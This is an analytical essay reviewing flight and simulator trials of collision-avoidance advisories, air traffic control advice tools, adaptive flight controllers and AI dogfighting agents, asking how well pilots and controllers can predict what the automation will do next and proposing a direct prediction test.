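*ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019) SC-228 WG 1.3 Results Outbrief* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which 16 active-duty drone pilots used a mouse and keyboard to fly a simulated MQ-9, a large military drone. Each pilot flew four missions of about 45 minutes, each with six scripted conflicts with other aircraft. ACAS Xu usually begins with a yellow alert, which leaves the pilot to choose a manoeuvre and agree it with air traffic control. If the danger grows, it issues an advisory with a target heading, a vertical speed or both. Pilots had five seconds to send the first advisory to the aircraft and 2.5 seconds to send each later change.

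In an earlier test, pilots who entered the manoeuvre themselves took more than seven seconds to begin a turn and about nine to begin a combined manoeuvre. NASA therefore had the control station fill in the numbers, and the pilot only had to click "Send". The average time fell to 2.9 seconds for first advisories, and 97 per cent met the limit. These quick responses are weak evidence that pilots anticipated the advice, because a pilot can click "Send" on any number that appears.

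Pilots followed 64 of 68 vertical advisories and between 88 and 98 per cent of initial turns, but only 51 per cent of updated headings. A turn advisory went through four or five target headings on average, even though NASA had limited changes to one every five seconds. Pilots ignored the updates mainly because they saw them as redundant, rather than surprising or dangerous. They explained that they were "already headed that direction", and they were still turning the right way when the target heading changed. They may also have missed some updates, since no spoken alert accompanied a new heading.

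The changing headings matter for anticipation because a pilot could not reliably predict the last heading from the first. When a NASA researcher later flew 12 advisories with a revised version, the first update tended to enlarge the turn and the second tended to reduce it.

*UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, by Smith, Rorie and colleagues, reports the pilots' ratings. On a five-point scale, pilots rated the stability of the yellow alerts 4.4 and that of the advisories 3.8. They rated the idea of letting the aircraft carry out advisories automatically only 2.5, because they wanted to be able to prevent undesirable manoeuvres. The same pilots had obeyed nearly every initial advisory, so obeying did not mean they trusted the system to act alone.

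### Manual and automatic manoeuvres in a helicopter simulator

*Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, by Smith, Rorie and colleagues, reports a NASA trial of automatic manoeuvres with ACAS Xr. Twelve helicopter pilots flew three sets of ten encounters in a fixed simulator of an electric aircraft. In one set, they waited for an advisory and followed it by hand. In another, the aircraft began the manoeuvre itself within a second, and the pilot could take over. In the third, pilots could act on the yellow guidance that appeared before an advisory. This version of ACAS Xr had no information about terrain.

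Pilots contradicted 20 advisories, or about 7 per cent of the total:

| What the pilot did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Stopped descending because the ground seemed too close | 10 |
| Ignored a turn that continued or changed after they felt they had turned enough | 3 |
| Climbed or descended instead of turning | 3 |
| Returned to course before the advisory ended | 2 |
| Ignored a climb or descent added to a turn | 2 |

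In at least the first 16 cases, the pilots thought the advice was wrong or excessive. In the last two, a second instruction arrived while the pilot was still carrying out the first. Surprise is most plausible in these two cases, but Smith and colleagues give no reason for them.

Pilots would have found it hard to predict the turns from the first instruction. The initial target heading called for an average turn of about 64 degrees and the final one for about 111. Almost all the turn advisories (98 per cent) changed at least once, so a pilot could in principle have learned to expect a much larger turn than the display first showed, but nobody tested whether any did. Nine of the 12 pilots complained that the turns lasted too long, changed too often or were too large.

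Response times may reflect what pilots expected. Pilots began turns after 1.4 seconds on average and climbs or descents after 2.7 seconds. Smith and colleagues suggest that pilots had come to expect turns, which were much more common. About 82 per cent of the advisories in the manual and automatic sets included a turn, so someone who always predicted one would usually have been right without looking at the traffic. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because vertical advisories were more common in NASA's next trial and pilots who had no earlier guidance still responded to them more slowly, taking 2.9 seconds against 1.8 in cruise and 6.1 against 4.1 in a hover.

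Better evidence of anticipation comes from the times when pilots switched the automation off, which happened during 8 of the 120 automatic avoidance manoeuvres, mostly because of terrain, and during 14 of the 120 automatic returns to course. After avoiding the other aircraft, the autopilot sometimes tried to rejoin its route by continuing the turn through a full circle, which could put it back on a collision course. In most of the 14 cases, pilots took over to avoid meeting the same aircraft again, which required them to predict where the autopilot was going.

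This success involved a very simple rule, though. The return function handed control back to the autopilot five seconds after all the warning bands had disappeared, so a pilot who knew the rule could predict the handover. The advisories come from an optimised table and have no comparably short description.

### Descending towards the ground in a hover

The next version of ACAS Xr could take account of the ground, and pilots disobeyed it more often. In *Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, Rorie, Smith and colleagues had six helicopter pilots each fly 60 encounters in a motion simulator, using two configurations of the system. The crewed configuration resembles TCAS II and blocks "descend" below 750 feet above the ground. The remote configuration, intended mainly for pilots on the ground, adds the earlier yellow guidance. It treats the ground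 as another aircraft to avoid, so it can continue a descent to a lower height.

| Phase of flight | Configuration | Advisories not fully followed | What pilots did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Crewed | 18% | Mostly climbed or descended when told to level off |
| Cruise | Remote | 11% | One apparent error, and one refusal when the aircraft were already moving apart |
| Hover | Crewed | 13% | Climbed or descended when told to level off, stopped a climb early, or climbed when told to turn |
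| Hover | Remote | 46% | Levelled off or climbed when told to descend |
| Approach | Remote | 18% | Mostly climbed or descended when told to level off |

The paper's abstract gives the hover figure as 0.4 instead of 0.46. Both values are far above the others, and in every refusal the pilot thought the ground was too close. The same six pilots never broke off a descent in the hover encounters with the crewed configuration, so the difference came from the advice rather than a general reluctance to obey.

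The pilots may also have been surprised at first to hear "descend" so low. But each flew ten hover encounters in a row, several of which the researchers had designed to produce a descent, so the instruction should soon have become familiar. Refusals should then have become rarer if surprise caused them, but continued if they reflected the pilots' judgement. Rorie and colleagues report only averages, which don't show whether refusals declined, but the pilots' stated reason suggests judgement. The researchers recommend calibrating the ground feature to what pilots find comfortable.

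The pilots, however, seem to have been right to refuse at least some of the advisories to level off. During approaches, these advisories often left too little vertical distance between the aircraft. Two near collisions occurred in each configuration, although advisories were switched off during approaches in the crewed one. Rorie and colleagues recommend removing level-off advisories from approaches. Better training in when to expect them would have made pilots less surprised, but it would not have improved the advice.

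The pilots' comfort ratings did not reveal the hover problem. In Smith and Rorie's *Helicopter Pilot Evaluations of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xr*, the same pilots rated their comfort with following advisories at low altitude at 4.0 out of 5 for the remote configuration and 3.8 for the crewed one, a difference that means nothing with only six pilots. Both ratings were high even though pilots had refused nearly half of the advisories in one condition. However, four of the six said they had disregarded some advisories because the guidance was inappropriate.

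Pilots also wanted to see the other aircraft before they manoeuvred, and sometimes relied on sight instead of the display, so they and the system could be acting on different information.

### Obeying advice that seems wrong

NASA flight-tested ACAS Xr in October 2023. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* describes 32 completed encounters between two real helicopters over Long Island Sound. Two NASA test pilots took turns in the aircraft that carried the system. The system issued 22 advisories, and the pilots overrode none.

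The pilots nevertheless judged the guidance from ACAS Xr unacceptable in three encounters. In one, the system advised a climb, added a turn, and then dropped the climb. The turn continued for another 30 seconds, until the helicopter had changed direction by 122 degrees. In the other two, "climb" changed to "level off" after a few seconds and then back to "climb". The pilots saw no reason to stop climbing while the aircraft were still too close, and the changes made ACAS Xr seem unreliable to them.

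That sounds much more like surprise than the refusals in the hover did, but it did not affect the compliance rate. Rorie and Smith offer several explanations. The helicopters never flew low enough for the ground to matter, the pilots could see the other aircraft, and the formality of a flight test may have made them more willing to let the guidance continue. In more than half of the encounters with advisories, the helicopter also flew the manoeuvre automatically, so the pilot could comply by doing nothing.

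Compliance is therefore weak evidence of anticipation. The fast responses in the simulators are also weak evidence, because they partly reflect the set-up. Pilots knew that each encounter, lasting about five minutes, would contain a conflict, and the Xr simulators had no other traffic to distract them. Smith and colleagues consider the response times in their trial the fastest anyone could reasonably expect with those controls. On an ordinary flight, an advisory would be far rarer and pilots would have less reason to be ready for it.

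### Advisories on controllers' screens

When a pilot follows an advisory, the aircraft leaves the path cleared by air traffic control. The controller often learns why only from the pilot's radio report, which may be late, incomplete or wrong. After the mid-air collision over Überlingen in July 2002, a European safety group recommended studying whether controllers should see advisories on their radar screens.

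*RADE-1 Experimental Report* (Dehn, 2009) describes a first experiment, which EUROCONTROL ran in November 2003 using TCAS, not ACAS X. Thirty controllers from ten European centres each watched 15 replays based on real incidents, as if supervising a trainee, but could not give instructions. One display showed no advisories. A second added the word "TCAS" to the aircraft's label, and a third showed the exact advisory in abbreviated form. The fourth combined the abbreviated advisory with flashing text, a recorded voice and, for some controllers, a vibrating seat cushion, which they disliked.

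After each replay, controllers took a memory test. With advisories on the screen, they were better at recalling which advisory the pilot had received and whether the pilot had followed it. They were no better at recalling the conflict or identifying new conflicts caused by the manoeuvre. Their ratings of their own awareness did not improve either.

Even the improvement is only weak evidence of better anticipation. Dehn counted an answer about the type of advisory as correct only if the controller had received that information, not if he or she had worked it out from the aircraft's movement, so the test mostly measured whether the screen supplied facts that pilots had failed to report. The last question, about new conflicts, came closer to testing whether controllers could anticipate the consequences, but the display made no reliable difference to their answers. Most mistakes on that question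 came from controllers who saw a possible conflict that never became a problem.

Controllers were more positive, and most saw clear benefits. Dehn concludes that the display can help them anticipate manoeuvres because it is faster and more reliable than a radio report. In many of the replays, controllers claimed that they could predict the advisories. The experimenters did not record those predictions in advance, so hindsight may account for some of the claims. Controllers do have useful knowledge for predicting advisories, since they can see both aircraft and know the clearances. But TCAS II normally advised only climbs, descents and limits on vertical speed, so they had far fewer possibilities to consider than with ACAS Xu.

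NASA's Xu trial adds little evidence about controllers. Two retired controllers managed the simulated airspace and said informally that the drone's manoeuvres were acceptable, but Monk and colleagues did not interview them systematically, and both had taken part in similar trials before. The turns deserve closer study. A controller can often keep other traffic clear of a climb of a few hundred feet, but a turn that grows in steps from 64 to 111 degrees could take an aircraft towards others that were not part of the original conflict.

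### Advice that resembles the controller's own

Air traffic controllers may soon receive advice from learned systems as well as having to cope with advice to pilots. The European project MAHALO studied how controllers' understanding, trust, acceptance and workload depend on how closely such advice matches their own strategy and how much the system explains. The researchers call this match "conformance". It resembles the alignment that helped people predict rankings of social media posts.

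*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, one of the project's papers, names the four combinations. "Stupid AI" does strange things for no apparent reason, "Peculiar AI" does strange things for reasons the controller understands, "Confusing AI" does the right thing for reasons the controller doesn't understand, and "Perfect AI" does the right thing for reasons the controller understands. Confusing AI might be easier to anticipate than Peculiar AI, because a controller can predict its solution by asking "What would I do?" The explanation of a strange solution arrives only with the solution, too late to help the controller predict it.

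Let *h*(*x*) be what the controller would do in situation *x*. A controller who predicts the system's actions from his or her own habits has the mental model *m*(*x*) = *h*(*x*), which is right whenever the system's policy π(*x*) equals *h*(*x*). If the system matches those habits in 80 per cent of conflicts, the predictions are right 80 per cent of the time.

People are not perfectly consistent, however, so a system that imitates a controller more closely can be harder for that controller to predict. Suppose a controller resolves a certain conflict by turning aircraft A 70 per cent of the time and aircraft B the other 30, and forecasts the system's choices in the same proportions. The forecasts would be right 70 per cent of the time if the system always turned A, but only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if it chose at random in the same proportions as the controller.

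Westin, Borst and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. In the MUFASA project, 16 controllers received advice that was sometimes a disguised replay of their own earlier solution. They accepted the replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. In the other, Van Rooijen and colleagues trained a separate neural network on data from each of 12 novices. These networks predicted a person's solutions better than a network trained on the whole group, and worked best for people who were consistent.

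### The MAHALO experiment

Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. (*Learning for Air Traffic Management*, another paper from the project, gives the total as 35.) Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, in six traffic situations repeated six times each. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine tasks and recommended turns to resolve conflicts. They faced two situations nine times each, so that everyone saw every combination of three sources of advice and three levels of explanation.

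The sources were:

- a personal model, which matched the individual controller's habits;
- a group model, a neural network trained on 720 solutions in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden;
- an optimised model, which ignored controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

The optimised model combined reinforcement learning with an existing formula in which aircraft repel each other and destinations attract them. Training adjusted the formula's look-ahead and its target separation between aircraft.

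At the lowest level of explanation, controllers saw only a line showing the advised heading. The next level added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. The highest level also described the solution in words, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. Controllers could accept or change the advice, and those in Sweden could also reject it. The simulator then paused while they rated how much they agreed with the advice, how well they understood it and whether they would have done the same.

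The source of the advice affected how controllers resolved the conflict, whether they accepted the advice, how much they agreed with it and how similar they thought it was to their own solution. Westin and colleagues list no main effect of the amount of explanation in their summary of results. For the optimised advice, the distance at which the aircraft would pass was particularly important, and controllers responded more positively if the distance they preferred was close to the model's target.

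These results support the idea that conformance helps advice gain acceptance and, less directly, that it makes advice predictable. Controllers gave their ratings after seeing the solution, when it is easy to say "I would have done that." Since the simulator already paused, the researchers could have paused it just before the advice appeared and asked controllers to predict which aircraft would turn, and which way.

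The researchers also did not really use machine learning for the personal models, because individual controllers had not provided enough data to train a reliable network. Instead, they built each model by analysing the consistent patterns in that person's solutions. This was a sensible way to test the effect of personal advice, but a real system would have to learn a controller's habits across a whole working sector. If 36 solutions are too few for six simple situations, such a system will need far more, and the controller's habits may change once they begin to follow its advice.

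CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the European Commission's summary of the MUFASA project, reports that controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to accept every solution without inspecting it. Inspection takes time, but probably less when the advice is familiar, which may be why controllers responded faster to their own solutions.

### What familiar advice costs

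A system that copies its operator can't offer a better solution than the operator would find, but in routine air traffic control a better solution may save little. Suppose two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude. The controller turns one of them 40 nautical miles before the point where they would meet and returns it to its route 40 miles beyond that point. Passing 5 miles from the other aircraft adds about 0.6 miles to its flight, and passing at the controller's preferred distance of 8 miles adds about 1.6. An advisory system that adopts the controller's preference would therefore add about one mile, which seems acceptable if the controller can then foresee its advice.

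If passing distance matters as much to controllers as MAHALO's result suggests, a system could compromise by letting each controller set that distance and optimising everything else itself. The advice might still turn an aircraft the controller didn't expect it to, but it would no longer look unsafe to someone used to a wider margin.

Matching people's habits can do much more harm in collision avoidance. In the earlier example, where the traffic was above and descending, moving away from it gave 400 feet less separation than climbing. A system tuned to match a pilot's habit of moving away would be easier to predict but less safe. It would also repeat pilots' mistakes, and operators are unlikely to catch a mistake they would have made themselves.

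The ACAS Xr trials contain examples of both kinds. On approach, pilots preferred climbing or descending to levelling off, and the near collisions suggest that designers should adopt this preference. The "descend" advisories in a hover are harder to judge. No near collisions occurred during hovers in either configuration, so the trial gives no sign that the lower descents were necessary. But with six pilots and so few encounters, it can't rule out that they sometimes would be. If they are, it would be better to teach pilots when to expect a low descent than to remove it. The training would have to explain how much ground clearance the system preserves, because these pilots had heard the advisory repeatedly and still did not believe it was safe.

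## Flight experiments with adaptive controllers and learned combat agents

ACAS X follows a fixed table, but an adaptive controller can make the aircraft respond differently to the same stick movement a minute later, even though the display shows no change of mode. Test pilots have met this problem on and off for decades. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, lists the F-94 fighter, the X-15 rocket plane, an F-16 and an F-15 among the aircraft that have carried such controllers.

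In these experiments pilots usually still fly by hand and have to predict how the aircraft will respond to the stick. Stick movements can change the controller's parameters, which the cockpit doesn't normally show, so pilots have to allow for the effect of their own flying on the controller.

### How a pilot and a controller can work against each other

In *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, Hanson, Miller and colleagues tested software that NASA had developed for the Space Launch System, a large rocket. They flew it on an F/A-18 jet, using a second program to make the jet respond like the rocket. The adaptive part multiplies the controller's steering command by a gain that is normally 1 and can range from 0.5 to 2. It raises the gain when the vehicle fails to follow its commands. It lowers the gain when it detects rapid oscillation in the control signal, which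 is treated as a sign of the rocket bending or its fuel sloshing. Otherwise the gain drifts back towards 1.

Each of these rules is sensible when an autopilot is steering. With a person steering, they can lead to the following:

1. The pilot sees a small pitch error and corrects it with quick stick movements.
2. The controller detects the rapid signal, mistakes it for vibration and lowers the gain.
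3. The vehicle becomes less responsive to the stick.
4. The pilot makes larger and quicker corrections to compensate.
5. The controller detects even more "vibration" and lowers the gain further, until it reaches 0.5.

If large errors build up as well, the first rule raises the gain again. The gain's upper limit is four times its lower limit, so a correction that was too weak a few seconds ago can now be far too strong. This can cause a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the vehicle's motion and sustain or worsen the oscillation.

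Two NASA research pilots flew 25 runs of about 70 seconds each, covering six scenarios with adaptation on or off. In the scenario without failures, the gain should have stayed near 1, but in three of four comparisons, adaptation led to equal or worse oscillation ratings, more work for the pilot and larger errors. In a scenario with two failures in the steering of the engines, adaptation made the autopilot more accurate but the pilots less accurate.

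One pilot flew a similar scenario, with wind shear, twice in a row with adaptation on. On the first attempt, the gain swung between its limits, and the pilot reported oscillations that seemed to be growing. On the second, the pilot made gentler corrections, and the gain stayed close to its values under the autopilot. The pilot had found a way of flying that hardly disturbed the gain, without learning to predict it. Gentle flying might not help in an emergency, when crews would be most likely to steer by hand. Hanson and Miller's team note that pilots naturally fly more aggressively after a failure, and they advise against combining manual steering with this adaptive controller unless the design changes.

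Adaptation was useful in other scenarios. In one, the controller's basic gain was too high and fuel was sloshing. Without adaptation, one pilot's corrections made the sloshing unstable, and the simulated rocket exceeded its load limit after about 48 seconds. The same pilot completed the run with adaptation. Two pilots are too few to show how common the harmful interaction would be, and both changed their technique early in the trial, which makes some of the ratings hard to compare.

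### How fast to adapt, and what to display

*Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* describes the pilot and the software as two adaptive controllers interacting. It reports a NASA experiment with failed control surfaces, in which slower adaptation by the software led to larger pitch and roll errors and more stick movement. Pilots sometimes changed how they flew while the software was still adapting. The paper recommends that the software adapt as fast as possible.

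Trujillo and Gregory (2013), in *Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting*, varied how long the controller took to restore the aircraft's normal response. Pilots benefited most when it took three seconds, following the intended path more closely and finding the aircraft easier to control. Adaptation also reduced their workload. The experiment presumably took place in a simulator, like the tracking experiment described below.

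Some pilots also had a display showing how much of the safe flight envelope a manoeuvre was using. The envelope is the range of manoeuvres the aircraft can safely make, and it can shrink after damage. With the display, altitude errors and mental demand increased, and controllability ratings fell slightly, although adaptation time had a much larger effect. Trujillo and Gregory suggest that greater awareness of the aircraft's state may outweigh these drawbacks. That is plausible for a pilot who would otherwise exceed a damaged aircraft's limits, but the display doesn't show how far the nose will move when the pilot next pulls the stick.

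A simulator tracking task gives some idea of which changes in an aircraft's response pilots most need to know about. In Trujillo and Gregory's *Piloting Changes to Changing Aircraft Dynamics*, four pilots each completed 35 runs of 30 seconds, following a moving pitch target. The simulator used no adaptive controller, and the aircraft's response stayed the same within a run but could differ between runs.

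| Change in the aircraft's response | Average tracking error (degrees) |
|---|---|
| No added delay | 1.85 |
| Delay of 0.075 seconds | 1.70 |
| Delay of 0.15 seconds | 2.28 |
| Natural frequency of 1.5 Hz (quick) | 1.64 |
| Natural frequency of 1 Hz | 1.70 |
| Natural frequency of 0.5 Hz (sluggish) | 2.46 |

Delay and sluggishness caused trouble only beyond a certain point, so a cockpit warning might not need to flag small changes. Tracking error varied more with the pilot than with any other factor, and the pilot with the fewest flying hours had larger errors than the others.

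Trujillo and Gregory wanted these data for a model of the pilot. Their aim in *Wetware, Hardware, or Software Incapacitation* is to predict the pilot's stick movements while the aircraft's response is changing. This is the reverse of a pilot predicting the controller, but it could still help, because a controller that could recognise the pilot's corrections would be less likely to mistake them for vibration.

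### Simple and complex controllers in flight

Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues made their comparison in real flight, on an F-18 with simulated failures. The pilots flew a conventional controller with no adaptation and three adaptive versions of it. The simplest in effect had one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll. The second used a more elaborate rule to update these parameters, so that it wouldn't adapt too much. The third added another parameter in each axis to counter outside disturbances.

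Only one pilot flew all four controllers on a healthy aircraft, while trying to keep a gunsight on another aircraft during a hard turn. The two simpler adaptive controllers were still rated satisfactory, which means 1 to 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent and 10 is the worst. The most complex one scored 5 for bringing the sight onto the target. Its additional pitch parameter fluctuated even without a fault, which altered the pilot's commands. The pilot had to stop correcting for a moment and let the motion die out.

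The researchers then removed 80 per cent of the aircraft's pitch damping, the effect that makes pitching motions die out. All three adaptive controllers made it easier to bring the sight onto the target than the conventional one did, but both pilots who flew this failure said all three lacked predictability. With the second controller, one pilot tracked the target about as accurately as with a healthy aircraft, but gave a rating of 5 instead of 2. Judged on tracking error alone, that controller would have appeared to largely solve the problem.

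The worst oscillation happened with the second controller after a simulated loss of roll damping. If the healthy aircraft's damping is 1, the failure removed 1.17 and left −0.17, so a roll would tend to speed up instead of dying out. The controller had correctly restored the missing 1.17. Then the wingtip wake of the aircraft ahead caused a steady roll error, which the controller adapted to incorrectly. Over a few seconds, its parameter fell to zero, which brought back the effect of the failure, and then grew to roughly its original size with the opposite sign. This took the damping from 1 to −0.17 and then to about −1.34. The pilot's stick, the simulated failure and the display label had not changed.

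The advice to adapt as fast as possible is sound if the controller settles on the right response and stays there. If the controller can also adapt to a wake or to the pilot, faster adaptation gives the pilot less time to notice the change.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights with a neural network that kept learning in the air. The network was little more than a weighted sum of its inputs, and it adjusted the weights whenever the aircraft's response differed enough from what the designers wanted. Two test pilots flew a modified F-15 in formation with another aircraft while the software held one of the F-15's two movable tail surfaces still, either at its normal position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. The table shows the pilots' Cooper-Harper ratings for holding position precisely. With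 adaptation on, pilot B rated pitch and roll separately.

| Angle of the fixed surface | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Without adaptation, pilot A first found the aircraft "real unpredictable in pitch". On a later flight with the same failure, the pilot's rating improved from 5 to 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes conclude that the pilots had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, which they could do because it responded the same way every time.

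With adaptation, pilot B had a roll oscillation at 0 and 2 degrees but not at 4, the largest failure. The three angles should have felt almost identical in formation flight once the aircraft had settled. The difference came from a network weight that fed roll commands into the pitch axis, which had settled at a higher value in the two bad cases than in the others. Pilot A flew the same failures without the roll oscillation. So even a pilot who knew exactly what had failed would not have known how the aircraft would respond, because this also depended on how the network had adapted during the flight.

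Engineers have since tried to make such side effects easier to notice. *Complexity and Pilot Workload Metrics for the Evaluation of Adaptive Flight Controls* (Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, 2014) proposes a scale for rating the nuisance that adaptation causes. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes a system that reduces oscillations and changes the force on the stick to alert the pilot that the system is active. The pilot can then know not to rely on the usual response, but needs more than the change in force to predict the new one.

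### Trusting an agent in a dogfight

VISTA, an F-16 that had carried an adaptive controller, later flew with learned ones. Now designated the X-62A, it took part in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that the programme uses dogfights (close-range air combat) to develop autonomy that pilots can trust. The agent handles the dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle. In 2020, the winning agent in a DARPA competition beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

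Test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses as a measure of trust. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the agent generated the control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. The test pilots therefore experienced real manoeuvres and *g*-forces, but the safety pilot could have smoothed or delayed the agent's commands.

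In a live-flight experiment funded by the Air Force Test Pilot School, nine pilots went through nine combat scenarios. They worked on a mission-management task while monitoring an agent that was supposedly flying their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, their workload, their task performance and whether they disengaged the agent. They found that disengagements, workload and the share of attention pilots gave to checking on the agent could serve as indicators of trust, and they compared these measures with conventional questionnaires. They had not yet worked out how to tell whether a pilot trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

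*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. Participants also flew real combat manoeuvres, but the agents were only "simulated to be in control", so a person was presumably flying. With the system on, pilots did better at their tasks, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. This is good evidence that directing attention can help a busy pilot. But such a system could produce all three results without teaching pilots anything about the agent's next turn, for example by signalling when it was safe to look away.

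Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes a display that comes closer to predicting the agent's actions. It appeared in a virtual-reality headset and showed whether the agent considered itself to be attacking, defending or neither, along with an estimated chance of winning. An estimate like this helps in a different way, because it concerns success rather than the choice of action. A third indicator showed the direction and strength of the manoeuvre the agent would make some seconds later, and a voice warned of high *g*-forces.

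The manoeuvre indicator was not fully working when pilots evaluated the display, so its value is unknown. Its announcements can also go out of date quickly, because the agent reconsiders its plan in less than a second. If an agent reconsidered twice a second, with a 5 per cent chance of changing its plan each time, it would reconsider six times in three seconds. About 26 per cent of manoeuvres announced three seconds ahead would then be abandoned before the aircraft moved (1 − 0.95⁶). Taylor recommends slowing the information down to a rate that people can perceive. This makes the display easier to read, but it can leave an abandoned plan on the screen for longer.

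### What pilots have said about the X-62A and Centaur

On the X-62A, the agent moved the controls itself. Defense One (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. These led to what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first in-air tests of an AI-flown F-16 against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots aboard could disengage the agent, but Edwards Air Force Base states that they never had to during the dogfights.

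Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, has flown aboard the X-62A. In Aerospace America, he compares the experience to flying with a student, where "you don't always know what's going through the student's mind". This suggests some uncertainty about the agent but doesn't show how well he could predict its actions. An instructor who can't tell what a student is thinking may still know, from teaching many others, that this one is about to pull too hard, but instructors have no comparable experience of how agents go wrong.

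Pilots aboard the X-62A also had little chance to get used to any one agent. Developers often changed the software overnight and loaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or already flying, and the team swapped agents from different companies during the flights. These changes helped develop the agents quickly, but a pilot's mental model from one flight might have been out of date by the next. Practice in a simulator may not have fully prepared pilots either, because DARPA reports that the agents behaved somewhat differently in the air.

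In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, in its Gripen E fighter. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three flights, the last against a Gripen D with a human crew. The scenarios involved combat at distances where pilots cannot see each other. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles.

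Accounts of the Gripen E tests differ on who moved the controls. Saab (2025) states that the aircraft gave control to Centaur, Helsing's AI agent, and Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* adds that a safety pilot was ready to take over. But Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the first two tests used a simulator and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands in the third. Saab is the more direct source. The difference affects anticipation because a pilot who carries out the commands learns of each one just before the aircraft moves, while a pilot who only monitors may learn of it from the movement.

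Saab and Helsing's public comments are mostly about performance. Johan Segertoft, who leads Saab's Gripen business, said Centaur would free the pilot to think about other things. Marcus Wandt, a Saab test pilot and executive, said human pilots could no longer count on beating an opponent with such help. Neither addressed whether the pilot on board knew what Centaur would do next. n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026) reports that Centaur has since outwitted human pilots in simulated combat. Helsing plans to fly its uncrewed CA-1 Europa jet for the first time in 2027.

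In combat, an agent benefits from being hard for its opponent to predict. Training that rewards winning could therefore favour manoeuvres that surprise experienced pilots, including the one on board. A display like Taylor's could help by giving that pilot information the opponent doesn't have.

The US Air Force has now moved flight tests of AI control to modified standard F-16s. DARPA (2026) describes a switch that lets the pilot change between human and AI control. The switch setting shows who is in control, but the pilot cannot predict from it what the aircraft will do, as they could with a mode like "altitude hold". Under AI control, the aircraft may make anything from gentle to violent turns.

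### Adding a prediction test

Gaze, workload and trust can't show whether a pilot can predict an agent, because each has several possible causes. A pilot may rarely check on the agent because its next move is obvious, or because the other task is more interesting. Workload may be low for either reason. A pilot may disengage the agent after foreseeing a dangerous manoeuvre or after being startled by a safe one.

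Even perfectly calibrated trust would not show that a pilot can anticipate the agent, because someone who correctly believes that it wins 75 per cent of its fights may still have no idea which way it will turn.

A direct test of anticipation would be fairly easy to add. At random moments in the dogfight, a tone would sound and the pilot would predict whether the agent will keep, tighten, ease or reverse its turn in the next three seconds. A recorder would store the agent's commands for comparison. In a set-up like the L-29's, the prediction should be checked against the agent's command rather than the aircraft's motion, because the safety pilot's reactions affect the motion. If a person played the agent, the test would measure how well one pilot predicts another.

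A pilot's score should be compared with that of someone who always answers "the same", because turns last for a while. If the agent keeps its current turn in 85 per cent of three-second periods, that answer scores 85 per cent, and a pilot who scores 88 per cent has closed only a fifth of the gap to perfect prediction. Researchers could add a session on the ground in which they replay recordings of the flight and stop half of them just before the agent changes its manoeuvre, so that "the same" is right only half the time.

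Pilots should also say, in separate trials, what they would do themselves. Pilots who predict the agent correctly only when it flies as they would have probably not learned much about it.

Nine pilots would be enough for a first result. If each flew nine scenarios with three questions in each, they would give 243 answers. With accuracy near 50 per cent and independent answers, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for the group and 19 for a single pilot with 27 answers. The questions would add to the pilot's workload, so some flights should leave them out. With both kinds of flight, researchers could check whether the pilots who look at the agent least predict it best. If so, gaze might become a useful sign of anticipation.

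Before making a small, standard stick movement, a pilot flying with an adaptive controller could say how many degrees the nose will move in the next second. Repeating the test before a simulated failure, just after it and a minute later would show whether the pilot's expectations had adjusted to the controller's new parameters. The movement would have to be slow and smooth, or the controller might adapt to the test itself.

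## Drivers' reports on supervising neural-network driving systems

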